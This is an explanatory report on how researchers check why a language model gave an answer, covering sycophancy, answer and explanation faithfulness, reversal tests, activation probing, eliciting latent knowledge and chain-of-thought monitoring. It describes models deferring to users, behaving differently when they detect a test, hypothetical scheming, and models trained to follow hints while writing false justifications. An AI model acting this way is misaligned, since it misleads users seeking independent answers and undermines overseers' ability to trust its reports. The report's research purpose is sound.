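# Verifying Why a Language Model Gave Its Answer: Evidence from Outputs and from Internal Computation

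## Background: agreement, reasons and the inside of a language model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer users. Suppose a user tells an assistant "I believe 18 − 12 = 6" and asks for the answer, and the assistant replies that 18 − 12 is 6. Either of two causes could have produced this exact reply. The model may have done the subtraction, and would have answered 6 whatever the user believed. Or it may have copied the number in the user's message, and would have answered 5 if the user had believed the answer was 5.

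Why a model agrees with a user matters little when the question is a subtraction. But people also ask assistants whether two drugs are safe to combine, usually because they want a second opinion. A reply that only repeats their own opinion is worthless as a check, even when it happens to be right. To find out why a model agreed, researchers compare its answers across prompts, read the reasoning it writes out, and examine the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

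### Sycophancy and where it comes from

Repeating the user's number because it is the user's is a small case of sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user because the user holds the view, whatever the model's own assessment of the question. Published definitions differ mostly on whether the answer has to be wrong. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) attributes the popular definition to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which describes sycophantic responses as matching the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) does not require the answer to be wrong. It counts a response as sycophantic when the user gives a cue, the response shifts towards it, and the shift damages the response's independence, its scrutiny of premises or its grounding in evidence.

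Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only inappropriate agreement, because they consider confirming a correct claim simply helpful. This is a sensible way to grade replies, but it doesn't catch a model that gets the right answer by copying the user's 6. The same model will give the wrong answer when the next user says 5.

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes "substantive" sycophancy, where the model's judgment shifts with the user's, from "social" sycophancy, such as praise and validation, which can leave that judgment unchanged. Only substantive sycophancy is relevant to why a model gave its answer.

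Language models probably tend to agree with users partly because they are trained on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict those choices, and then train the assistant to write responses that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to pick responses that agree with them, the assistant is rewarded for agreeing. Sharma and colleagues looked for this tendency in 15,000 comparisons from a dataset collected by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label each pair of responses on 23 features and fitted a regression to predict which response people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the probability of a response being preferred by more than about 6 per cent, and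 people also tended to prefer truthful responses.

A small bias can grow in training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that whether further training increases or decreases endorsement of the user's belief depends on the covariance between endorsement and reward among the responses the model already produces. If the responses that endorse the belief tend to get more reward, further training produces more endorsement.

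The size of the initial bias depends on the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable of two responses than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's dataset, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. It was often widest where the user's claim was valid. Agreeing is a good reply in those cases, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that rewarding it may still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general. A rater who sees only the text cannot reward a model for doing the subtraction without also rewarding it for copying.

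The best-known failure of this kind is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing on 28 April because it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the update had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not isolate the effect of any one change. Before the launch, automated tests had looked good and the users who tried the model had liked it. Some expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch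 test for sycophancy and released the update.

### Reasons, answers and explanations

In this report, the reason for an answer is its cause, meaning whatever in the prompt and the computation that followed produced the answer. In everyday speech, "reason" can also mean a justification. If the model answered 6 by copying the number, the fact that 18 − 12 = 6 justifies the answer but does not explain why the model gave it.

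An answer is faithful if the model's own assessment of the question produced it, whether or not the answer is correct. A model that gets the subtraction wrong and reports 7 has still answered faithfully. Copying the user's 6 would be unfaithful, even though 6 is correct.

To estimate a model's own assessment, researchers usually use the answer it gives when the prompt contains no opinion. This works well as long as that answer is stable, but often it is not. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, put each question to a model 50 or 100 times and computed the entropy of its answers, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of samples that chose a given option. H is zero when every sample gives the same answer. They then suggested a new, wrong option and counted how often the model switched to it. On business questions, GPT-5.4 switched 13.9 per cent of the time where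 its answers had been unanimous and 29.9 per cent where they had varied. For Llama 3.3 70B on economics questions, the figures were 7.0 and 77.2 per cent.

Guo and colleagues reserve the term "pure sycophancy" for cases where a model switches its answer at zero entropy. This measure of certainty is only approximate, since a model that gives fifty identical answers could still have something like a one-in-twenty chance of giving a different one on the next try. The distinction still matters because, when a model has no settled answer, a user's opinion may count as a little evidence, and giving it some weight is part of assessing the question. So we can clearly distinguish deferring to a user from learning from one only when the model would otherwise have answered firmly.

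An explanation is faithful if the reason it states matches what caused the answer. Our imagined model might copy the 6 and then add that 18 minus 10 is 8 and 8 minus 2 is 6. This explanation sounds plausible and each step is correct, but it is unfaithful because the steps played no part in producing the answer. If the model had written "I am going with your figure", its explanation would have been faithful, even though its answer would still have been unfaithful.

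Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insisted on distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model's reasoning would not need one. Checking the model's answer against an answer key doesn't show whether an explanation is faithful either, since a wrong answer can have a faithful explanation. They also expected strict faithfulness to be unattainable and proposed measuring faithfulness by degree.

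Nobody observes the decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different things. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, which is an easy proxy to test. "I am going with your figure" passes this test, because an observer who reads it would expect the model to answer 5 when the next user says 5. However, an explanation can pass without giving the real cause, by citing something that tends to accompany it.

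### The four cases

A user can be right or wrong, and the model can agree or disagree.

| | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model agrees** | The hard case: assessment and deference lead to the same reply | Deference, or a mistake the model would have made anyway |
| **Model disagrees** | The model errs, and not by deferring | The model resists the user's view |

Most experiments belong in the right-hand column, where a wrong claim conflicts with the correct answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, put a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" before four-option exam questions, always naming a wrong option. Seven small models then chose that option 63.7 per cent of the time on average. Not all of that is deference, since a model guessing at random would choose the user's option a quarter of the time. The effect of the opinion is the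 increase over how often the models choose the same option when the question is asked without it.

When the user is right and the model agrees, comparing its answers with and without the user's opinion doesn't reveal why it agreed, because the answer is 6 both times. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) call every such reply "genuine agreement", after keeping only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. This filter shows that the model can produce the answer unaided, but not that it did so when the user's answer was in the prompt. A detector trained on these labels learns to distinguish agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones, which is close to, but not the same as, distinguishing the two causes of agreement.

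### Inside a transformer

If the replies match, any remaining difference has to be in the computation. Today's large language models are almost all transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, that is, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, each token position has a residual stream: a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Leaving out a rescaling step, a layer updates the stream h in two stages:

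h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works within each token position. Attention moves information between positions through many attention heads running in parallel. Each head reads from the residual stream at some positions and writes to it at another. Different parts of the head control where it reads from and what information it moves. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

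In the subtraction example, the vector at the last position must end up favouring "6". The two possible causes of this are different routes through the network. A head could have copied the 6 from the user's sentence, or heads could have retrieved the 18 and the 12 and later layers could have computed the difference.

A model's activations are the vectors it computes between its input and its output. An activation with 4,000 entries is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and a direction in that space can represent a property of the text or of the reply. Vennemeyer and colleagues use a simple method to find such a direction. They average the activations over examples that have the property, then subtract the average over examples that lack it. Multiplying a new activation h by the resulting vector w, entry by entry, and summing the products gives a score, h · w, for how strongly the property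 is present. Researchers also train small classifiers, called probes, on activations to detect such properties.

The logit lens translates a middle-layer activation into tokens. It applies the model's last conversion step to the activation, as if it came from the final layer, and lists the tokens that score highest. This can work because every layer adds to the same running vector. Wang and colleagues used it on Llama 3.1 8B to track the correct option and the user's wrong option through the layers. Over the first ten layers, neither option was ahead, whether or not the prompt contained an opinion. At around layers 16 to 19, the correct option moved ahead when the prompt contained no opinion, and the user's option moved ahead when it did.

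*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens fails to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that its output is hard to interpret even where it seems to work, because the same content may take different forms in different layers. The lens also shows only what an activation implies about the next token, so it could miss other information the model holds at that layer.

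### Reading an activation and changing it

All of these methods can show that information is present at some point in the network, but showing that the model used it takes an intervention. For example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers found active features for Texas inside the model, where features are units that tend to stand for one recognisable concept. These features might have been active only because Texas is associated with Dallas, without affecting the answer. To test this, the researchers suppressed them and switched on features for California, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

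The difference between reading activations and changing them is especially important for sycophancy. The user's 6 is in the prompt, so the activations probably contain some trace of it whether or not it influenced the reply. Removing the trace and checking whether the answer changes is more informative. Researchers can replace an activation with one from another run (patching), switch a component off (ablation), or add a vector that pushes the model in a chosen direction (steering).

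Interventions can mislead too. A strong enough intervention may force the model into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce, and Lindsey and colleagues needed stronger interventions for some swaps, where the replacement was not a US state. They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the one through Texas, and similar parallel paths in almost every prompt they studied. The subtraction could work the same way, with calculation and copying both supporting the answer 6. Removing either one would then leave the answer unchanged, and the only remaining question would be how much each had contributed.

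## What a model's answers can and cannot reveal

Most people who use or test a commercial model cannot inspect its internal computation. They can only send it prompts and compare the replies, and what they learn about why it gave an answer depends on which prompts they choose.

### Why the same replies can have different causes

The argument that replies alone cannot establish reasons has three premises and a conclusion:

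1. An output test yields only prompts and the replies to them.
2. Two processes with different reasons can give the same replies to every prompt in the test.
3. A rule that infers the reason from the replies must return the same verdict whenever the replies are the same.
4. So the rule either returns no verdict or is wrong about at least one of the two processes.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalizes this argument for the broader question of whether testing can establish which objectives or constraints govern a model. Two hypotheses about the model, θ and θ′, are equivalent under a test if P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every set of results D that the test could produce. If they are equivalent, no rule that uses only the results can tell them apart.

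The argument relies mostly on premise 2, and how much that premise matters depends on how many prompts the processes answer identically. Calculating 18 − 12 and copying the user's 6 give the same reply only when the user is right, so a tester can distinguish them by adding prompts in which the user is wrong. Other processes would give the same reply to every subtraction, whatever the user believed. For example, one model might calculate the answer and report it, while another calculates the answer, compares it with the user's number, and copies the user's number if the two match or reports its own if they don't. No output test could distinguish these models, but no user would be worse off with one than with the other. The argument is therefore a practical problem mainly when two processes would differ on prompts that the tester did not or could not try.

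### Reversing the user's view

Suppose a tester asks two models the same 100 yes-or-no questions, including the user's opinion each time, and the user is right on 95 of them. One model always repeats the user's opinion, while the other ignores it and works out each answer with 95 per cent accuracy, so both score 95 per cent.

The individual replies might still identify the echoing model, because it agrees with the user on all 100 questions. If the judging model's mistakes are unrelated to the user's, it should agree with the user on only about 90, almost all of them questions that both answer correctly. But people and models may well get the same hard questions wrong. If the judging model errs on exactly the five questions that the user got wrong, the two models' replies are identical.

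The tester then reverses the user's stated view on every question and runs the test again. The user is now right only 5 times, so the echoing model falls to 5 per cent while the judging model stays at 95. A model that echoes on a share e of the questions and judges the rest would score 0.05e + 0.95(1 − e) = 0.95 − 0.9e.

| | Accuracy, user's own view | Accuracy, view reversed | Average Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
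| **Echoes the user** | 95% | 5% | 1 |
| **Judges for itself** | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| **Echoes on a fifth of questions** | 95% | 77% | 0.2 |

The last column is the difference in answer probability under the two stated views. For a question q,

Δ(q) = P(yes | q, user says yes) − P(yes | q, user says no)

The tester estimates both probabilities by running each prompt many times. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that if a model gives in to the user on 20 per cent of runs, its most likely answer is still its original one, so a test that recorded only that answer would show no effect.

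This is the strongest check that needs only outputs. It doesn't require an answer key, because Δ compares the model's replies with each other. It also works in the hard case, where the user is right and the model agrees, since a model that copies the user's 6 will also copy a 5. Noël's *Belief Without Justification* describes models that state a fact correctly when asked neutrally, then disavow it once the user disagrees. A comparison across prompts can expose this gap. The paper calls it invisible to output-level evaluation, which is true of any single reply.

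In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) ran a test of this kind on Llama 3 8B, stating opposite opinions on 25 topics in separate prompts and asking whether the model agreed. The model agreed 90 per cent of the time that books are better than movies and disagreed about as often when the user preferred movies, so testing only the first opinion would have made a consistent preference look like deference. On seven other topics, including cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee, the model tended to agree with whichever side the user took, with an average agreement of 93 per cent (a Δ of about 0.86). On settled facts, such as the shape of the Earth, it agreed with the wrong statement less than 6 per cent of the time.

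The question also needs careful wording, because a model biased towards the word "yes" would agree with both sides of every topic, regardless of the user. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ask both whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable, then average the results so that much of the bias cancels.

### From a tendency to a single answer

The average Δ over 100 questions describes a tendency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) distinguishes general causal claims, such as "smoking causes cancer", from claims that one particular event caused another. Smoking can cause cancer in general without having caused a given smoker's cancer. Likewise, we can't tell from an average Δ of 0.2 which of the model's answers were due to the user.

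An average can also hide large differences between questions. Huang and Zhang replayed conversations in which a model had already judged a moral scenario, with and without an added line in which the user stated the opposite verdict, and compared how often the model changed its verdict. For Claude Sonnet 5, adding the user's opinion raised the rate of changed verdicts by 25.5 percentage points across 240 scenarios. The increase was 91.7 points on the ten scenarios where its own verdicts were most divided, and still 17.5 points where all 21 of its initial verdicts had agreed.

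Testing a single question many times gives a more specific result. Suppose a model replies "yes" in 90 of 100 runs when the user says the answer is yes, and in 60 of 100 when the user says it is no. At most 60 of the 90 "yes" replies would still have been "yes" if the user had said no, so at least 30 depended on the user's view. But a person who receives one of the 90 cannot tell from the reply whether it was one of those that did.

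An answer may also have two causes, each of which would have been enough to produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates one version with two assassins who aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and the other, seeing this, doesn't shoot. The first assassin caused the death, even though the second would have killed the dictator if the first had not fired.

A language model might copy any number the user offers and calculate only when there is none. If the user says the answer is 6 and the model would also calculate 6, deleting the user's opinion would leave the answer unchanged, so the opinion would look irrelevant. Changing the opinion to 5 is a better test in this case, because the model would then copy the 5.

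Changing the user's number is a less informative test when a model both calculates an answer and copies the user's number, and either process alone would have produced the same reply. Suppose both lead to 6. If the user's number is changed to 5, the new reply shows which process prevails when they conflict. Copying may have contributed to the original answer even if the model still answers 6, and calculation alone might have been enough to produce the original answer even if the model now answers 5.

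*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that tests which change one thing in the prompt or the activations and watch for a different result systematically miss a cause when a second process would produce the same answer without it. David Lewis, the philosopher who developed the best-known theory of causation based on such comparisons, thought that people have no clear judgment about which cause to credit when both processes run to completion. If he was right, whether the model calculated or copied its answer may have no single correct answer in such cases, even for someone who could see the entire computation.

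### Choosing the cue and the setting

To run the reversal test, the tester has to guess which part of the prompt affects the answer. The answer might depend on the user's profession or a leading phrase in the question rather than on "I think the answer is yes." If the tester reverses the stated opinion and leaves those other cues unchanged, Δ will be zero even though the model is still deferring to the user. Researchers who plant hints in a prompt and look for them in the model's written reasoning face the same limitation, since they can test only the hints they thought to plant.

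Small differences between cues can greatly change their effects. Huang and Zhang compared lines where the user states the opposite verdict with lines where the user challenges the model's verdict without offering another. Across ten models, the two kinds of pressure produced almost unrelated rankings, with an average correlation of −0.01. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 points more often when the user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion, but only 4.7 points more often after a mild challenge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the challenge had the larger effect, with an increase of 21.7 points compared with 13.1 for the opposing opinion.

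A tester can also vary something by accident. SycEval, a published benchmark, reported that models give in more often when the user objects before the model answers than after. Gupta and colleagues noticed that in SycEval's two mildest conditions, the early objections named an alternative answer and the late ones did not. They added late objections that named an answer, and found that naming one raised the share of replies matching the user's assertion by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. When both early and late objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five model-task combinations they tested.

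Even the placement of a formatting instruction can affect how often a model gives in to a user's objection. When Gupta and colleagues moved the instruction from the objection to the original question, Qwen2.5-3B gave in 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B gave in 7.8 points less often on the same 36 questions.

The model may also recognise that it is taking a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one, and guessing would give 0.5. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat its predecessors. Because the models were asked to make this distinction, the results don't show that they consider the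 possibility of a test unprompted or act on it.

An average score can hide that a model behaves differently in tests. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, prove this with two hypothetical models. One always behaves well in test-like settings and never in ordinary ones, while the other behaves well half the time in either setting. Each scores 50 per cent over an equal mix of settings. A tester has to measure the settings separately to tell the models apart, and may not have a convincing imitation of ordinary use. Models that behave differently in tests are easy to build, as Santos-Grueiro showed by training a small version of Llama to comply when the prompt explicitly signals an evaluation and to behave differently when it does not.

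How often this happens without deliberate training is less clear. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls awareness of evaluation the blind spot of any behavioural instrument, and mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. But it cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that saying they are being tested has little effect on how reasoning models behave.

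### When the user's opinion is evidence

A high Δ is not always a fault. In the worked example, the user is right 95 times out of 100, and it would be odd for a model that knew this to ignore the user's opinion. Suppose the user is right with probability r, the model's unaided judgment is right with probability m, their errors are independent, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct. When the two disagree, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the user is right:

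odds = r(1 − m) / [(1 − r)m]

If r and m are both 0.95, the odds are even. If the user's accuracy rises to 0.99, the odds are more than five to one in the user's favour. A model that used these figures to maximise its accuracy would follow the user every time, so it would have a Δ of 1 without being sycophantic.

The reversal test shows whether an answer depends on the user's opinion, but not whether that dependence is deference. To help separate the two, *BASIL* (2025) measures how far a stated belief moves the model's probabilities and whether the movement takes them further from the values given by Bayes' rule. It also attributes the same belief first to an unnamed third party and then to the user. If the probabilities move further towards the belief when it is the user's, the extra movement is better evidence of deference than the total movement, because the claim is the same in both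 cases.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, made similar comparisons with two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models. They took exam questions the models had answered correctly and added a claim that a particular wrong option was right. The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. But they followed experts, reference works and lookup tools far more often than the user, and they followed a source more often when its stated record was more accurate. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

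Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the models were seeking the user's approval. They compared a prompt in which the user would see the reply with one in which only an independent factual grader would see it. The user's wrong claim had about the same effect in both. This is evidence against simple approval-seeking, but both prompts also stated that the model's score depended only on factual correctness, which could have suppressed approval-seeking. The researchers conclude that much factual sycophancy comes from giving a user's claim more weight than the evidence for it deserves.

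The idea that models treat a user's opinion as evidence fits some models better than others. A model that does this should respond more to a professor's opinion than to a beginner's. But when Wang and colleagues varied the user's claimed expertise, agreement with the user's wrong answer changed by no more than 4.4 points in any of their seven small models.

A low Δ can also be misleading, because a model may rarely adopt suggestions from anyone, including the user. In another experiment by Shapira and colleagues, half of the questions were ones the model had first answered wrongly, and the prompt suggested the correct answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, so it looks much less sycophantic. But it adopted suggestions from credible sources only 27 per cent of the time, against 98 per cent for Sonnet 5. Some of Opus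 5's apparent independence from the user was therefore a general tendency to keep its first answer.

Testers can catch this by counting good changes separately from bad ones. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) splits the usual flip rate into four rates, by whether the model's answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and whether the user's opinion was correct. A single flip rate would include cases where the model switches to the right answer after the user has endorsed a wrong one, even though the model is plainly not following the user in those cases.

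### Eliciting latent knowledge

The reversal test needs no answer key, so a tester can run it on questions that nobody knows how to answer. If Δ is zero, the reply does not follow the user's stated view. But the model could still be reporting its prediction of what people in general would believe rather than its own assessment.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examines this possibility using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system's predictor takes a plan, which is a sequence of actions, and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People choose among plans by watching the predicted videos. Some plans protect the diamond, but others might replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and their videos would look just as good.

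To predict such a video correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering. The developers would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there, so they train an additional component, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The "direct translator" states what the predictor's internal state implies about the world. The "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and states that instead. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares their answers when the camera view is identical:

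| What happened | What the camera shows | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The diamond is safe** | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| **Someone stole it and hacked the camera** | The diamond | Yes | No |

The obvious way to train the reporter is to give it questions that people can answer with confidence and reward it for matching their answers. Let tᵢ be the direct translator's answer to question i, and hᵢ the answer that a person gives. The human simulator always answers hᵢ. If the training penalty, or loss, is the number of answers that differ from the person's, then:

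loss of direct translator = number of questions where tᵢ ≠ hᵢ

loss of human simulator = 0

If people answer every training question correctly and the predictor's state is also accurate, tᵢ equals hᵢ for every question. Both reporters then have zero loss, so training does not push towards the honest one. If people get five of 100 questions wrong, the direct translator has a loss of five because it answers those questions correctly, while the human simulator still has zero loss. Human mistakes therefore push training towards the simulator.

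Collecting harder training questions helps only up to a point. For example, one person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then record what really happened. A reporter that imitated an ordinary observer would fail on these questions. But if it imitated an observer who checks for every trick a person could devise, it could pass them all and still miss tampering that relied on physics no human understands.

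The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later offered prizes for solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but it had a counterexample for each main family of ideas. Some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the camera view is the same. ARC replied that a reporter's answers could vary without being any more honest, because it could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the possibilities a person would consider.

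These counterexamples describe worst cases, and Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* acknowledges that they may or may not come up in practice. Christiano and colleagues study them anyway because a method that relies on people to catch an AI system's mistakes could stop working, with little warning, as the system becomes more capable than the people checking it.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies the same distinction to language models. It proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality so that it might learn to answer as if an ideal evaluator were checking. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses no human labels and reports matching or exceeding human supervision on a range of tasks. However, it notes an earlier criticism by Farquhar and colleagues (2023) that unsupervised methods often fail to find knowledge because they pick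 up other prominent features instead.

A sycophantic assistant is a simpler case than the human simulator, since the user has usually stated the view that the assistant repeats. Experiments on activations suggest that assistants sometimes represent a user's claim as false and agree with it anyway, which is evidence that what a model reports can differ from what it represents. Reversing the user's stated view can expose sycophancy, but it would not expose a human simulator, which reports what a well-informed person would conclude from the available evidence. To expose a human simulator, a tester would need questions on which that evidence would mislead people and the tester knows the true answer.

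### When output tests are enough

For many practical purposes, people don't need to know why a model gave its answer. A developer choosing between two versions of an assistant needs to know which one changes its answers too readily on the kinds of questions its users ask, and a reversal test can measure that. The test prompts should resemble real ones because wording affects the results. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute that found a 24-point difference in measured sycophancy between prompts phrased as questions and those phrased in other ways.

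Output tests are also enough to prove that a problem exists. If a model repeatedly abandons a correct answer when only the user's opinion has changed, we know it can fail this way without examining its activations. Santos-Grueiro likewise credits behavioural tests with finding concrete failures and setting limits on behaviour within the conditions they cover.

A claim that failures are rare is harder to support, because a model may behave better in tests than in ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a model that schemes, meaning that it covertly works against its developers. A test finds scheming 5 per cent of the time, below a limit of 10 per cent, but if the model schemes 20 percentage points more often in ordinary use, the true rate there is 25 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to sycophancy if a model defers less to users when it recognises a test.

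People who want a second opinion can run a small version of the reversal test themselves. Someone who believes two drugs are safe to combine can say so when asking about them, then ask again in a new conversation while claiming to believe the opposite. If the answer changes with the stated belief, neither reply counts as independent confirmation, whatever happened inside the model. If the answer stays the same over several attempts, the stated belief probably didn't decide it. The model could still be repeating a common misconception about the drugs, and checking for that requires a source other than the model's replies.

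An investigator who wants to know why a model gave a particular piece of advice last month needs more than the model's answers. A developer also needs more than answers to get assurance about situations that no test can reproduce, or about questions whose answers no person can check.

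## The written chain of thought as evidence of the reason

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Someone who has only one reply agreeing with the user, and cannot rerun the prompt, can still read this chain of thought for signs of what produced the answer. In the subtraction example, the model might work through 18 − 12, or it might note that the user already gave the answer as 6.

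The written chain of thought helps people oversee AI systems. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026) reports that monitors that read a model's chain of thought outperform those that see only its actions, and that longer chains are typically easier to monitor. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is functioning as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The chain of thought has to provide more evidence to show why a model agreed with a user than to reveal misbehaviour, because the reply itself may look good.

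### Why written reasoning is still an output

A model generates each token from the ones before it, so a step in the chain of thought can help produce the answer, while an explanation written afterwards cannot. But the model also generates the chain of thought from the prompt, so the user's opinion in the prompt can change the reasoning as well as the answer.

Training doesn't necessarily make the written chain of thought a full record of how the model reached its answer. If developers reward a model for correct final answers, training favours steps that help it reach them, and noting where an idea came from seldom helps. A correct written subtraction could therefore come from a model that needed the steps or from one that copied the user's 6.

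### The hint experiment

To measure how often written reasoning leaves out a real influence, researchers need cases where they already know the influence. They create them by planting one:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "I think the answer is C".
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
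4. Count how many of the chains of thought in those cases mention the hint. A second model, the judge, usually does the reading.

The basic score is a simple proportion:

F = (switches to the hint where the reasoning mentions it) / (all switches to the hint)

Some of these switches have nothing to do with the hint, since a model may answer the same question differently the second time anyway. In those cases the reasoning has no influence to report. The usual correction estimates their number from switches to the other options. Among questions with n options where the first answer was not the hinted one, let p be the share where the model switches to the hint and q the share where it switches to something else. There are n − 2 other options, so chance should account for about q/(n − 2) of the switches to the hint. The proportion of those switches that the hint caused is then

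α = 1 − q / [(n − 2)p]

and the corrected score is F/α, with a maximum of 1.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions and switches to the hinted answer on 200 of them and to one of the two remaining options on 40. Those 40 switches average 20 per option, so about 20 of the 200 switches to the hinted answer are probably due to chance, and α is 0.9. If 45 of the 200 chains of thought mention the hint, F is 22.5 per cent, and dividing by α gives a corrected score of 25 per cent.

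### What the early experiments found

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) established the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Their hints included a user's suggested answer and worked examples in which the right answer was always "(A)". The models followed the hints and wrote plausible explanations that seldom mentioned them. Those models came before today's reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, and this longer reasoning might mention the hints more often.

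Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, tested this with two reasoning models. Some hints were neutral, such as a line attributing the answer to a Stanford professor. Others were more troubling, such as a message that told the model it had gained unauthorised access to the system and gave it the answer. Averaged over all kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. For the more troubling hints, the figures were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

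At rates like these, a chain of thought that doesn't mention the user's opinion tells a reader very little. Suppose that half of a model's agreeing answers are due to the user's opinion, that its reasoning mentions the opinion in 25 per cent of those cases, and that it never mentions the opinion otherwise. After reading a chain of thought that leaves the opinion out, the chance that the opinion caused the answer is

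(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.43

The reader's estimate has fallen only from 50 per cent to 43. With R1's rate, it falls to about 38 per cent. A chain of thought that does cite the user's opinion as its reason is much stronger evidence, because a model is unlikely to write that if it worked out the answer without using that opinion.

Chen and colleagues also tried to get Claude to mention hints more often by training it to make better use of its reasoning on hard mathematics and coding problems. The rate of mentions at first rose by a relative 63 per cent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 41 per cent on GPQA, a harder set of science questions, but it levelled off at 28 per cent and 20 per cent respectively.

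A further experiment rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to choose them on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in most of the test settings it mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time. On a question about which food or condition raises cancer risk, for example, a model might argue at length that the answer is fish without mentioning that a hint had named it. Giving a false justification is a more serious fault than leaving out the hint. But the reward made following the hint far more common than it would normally be, so the experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour but doesn't measure how often it happens.

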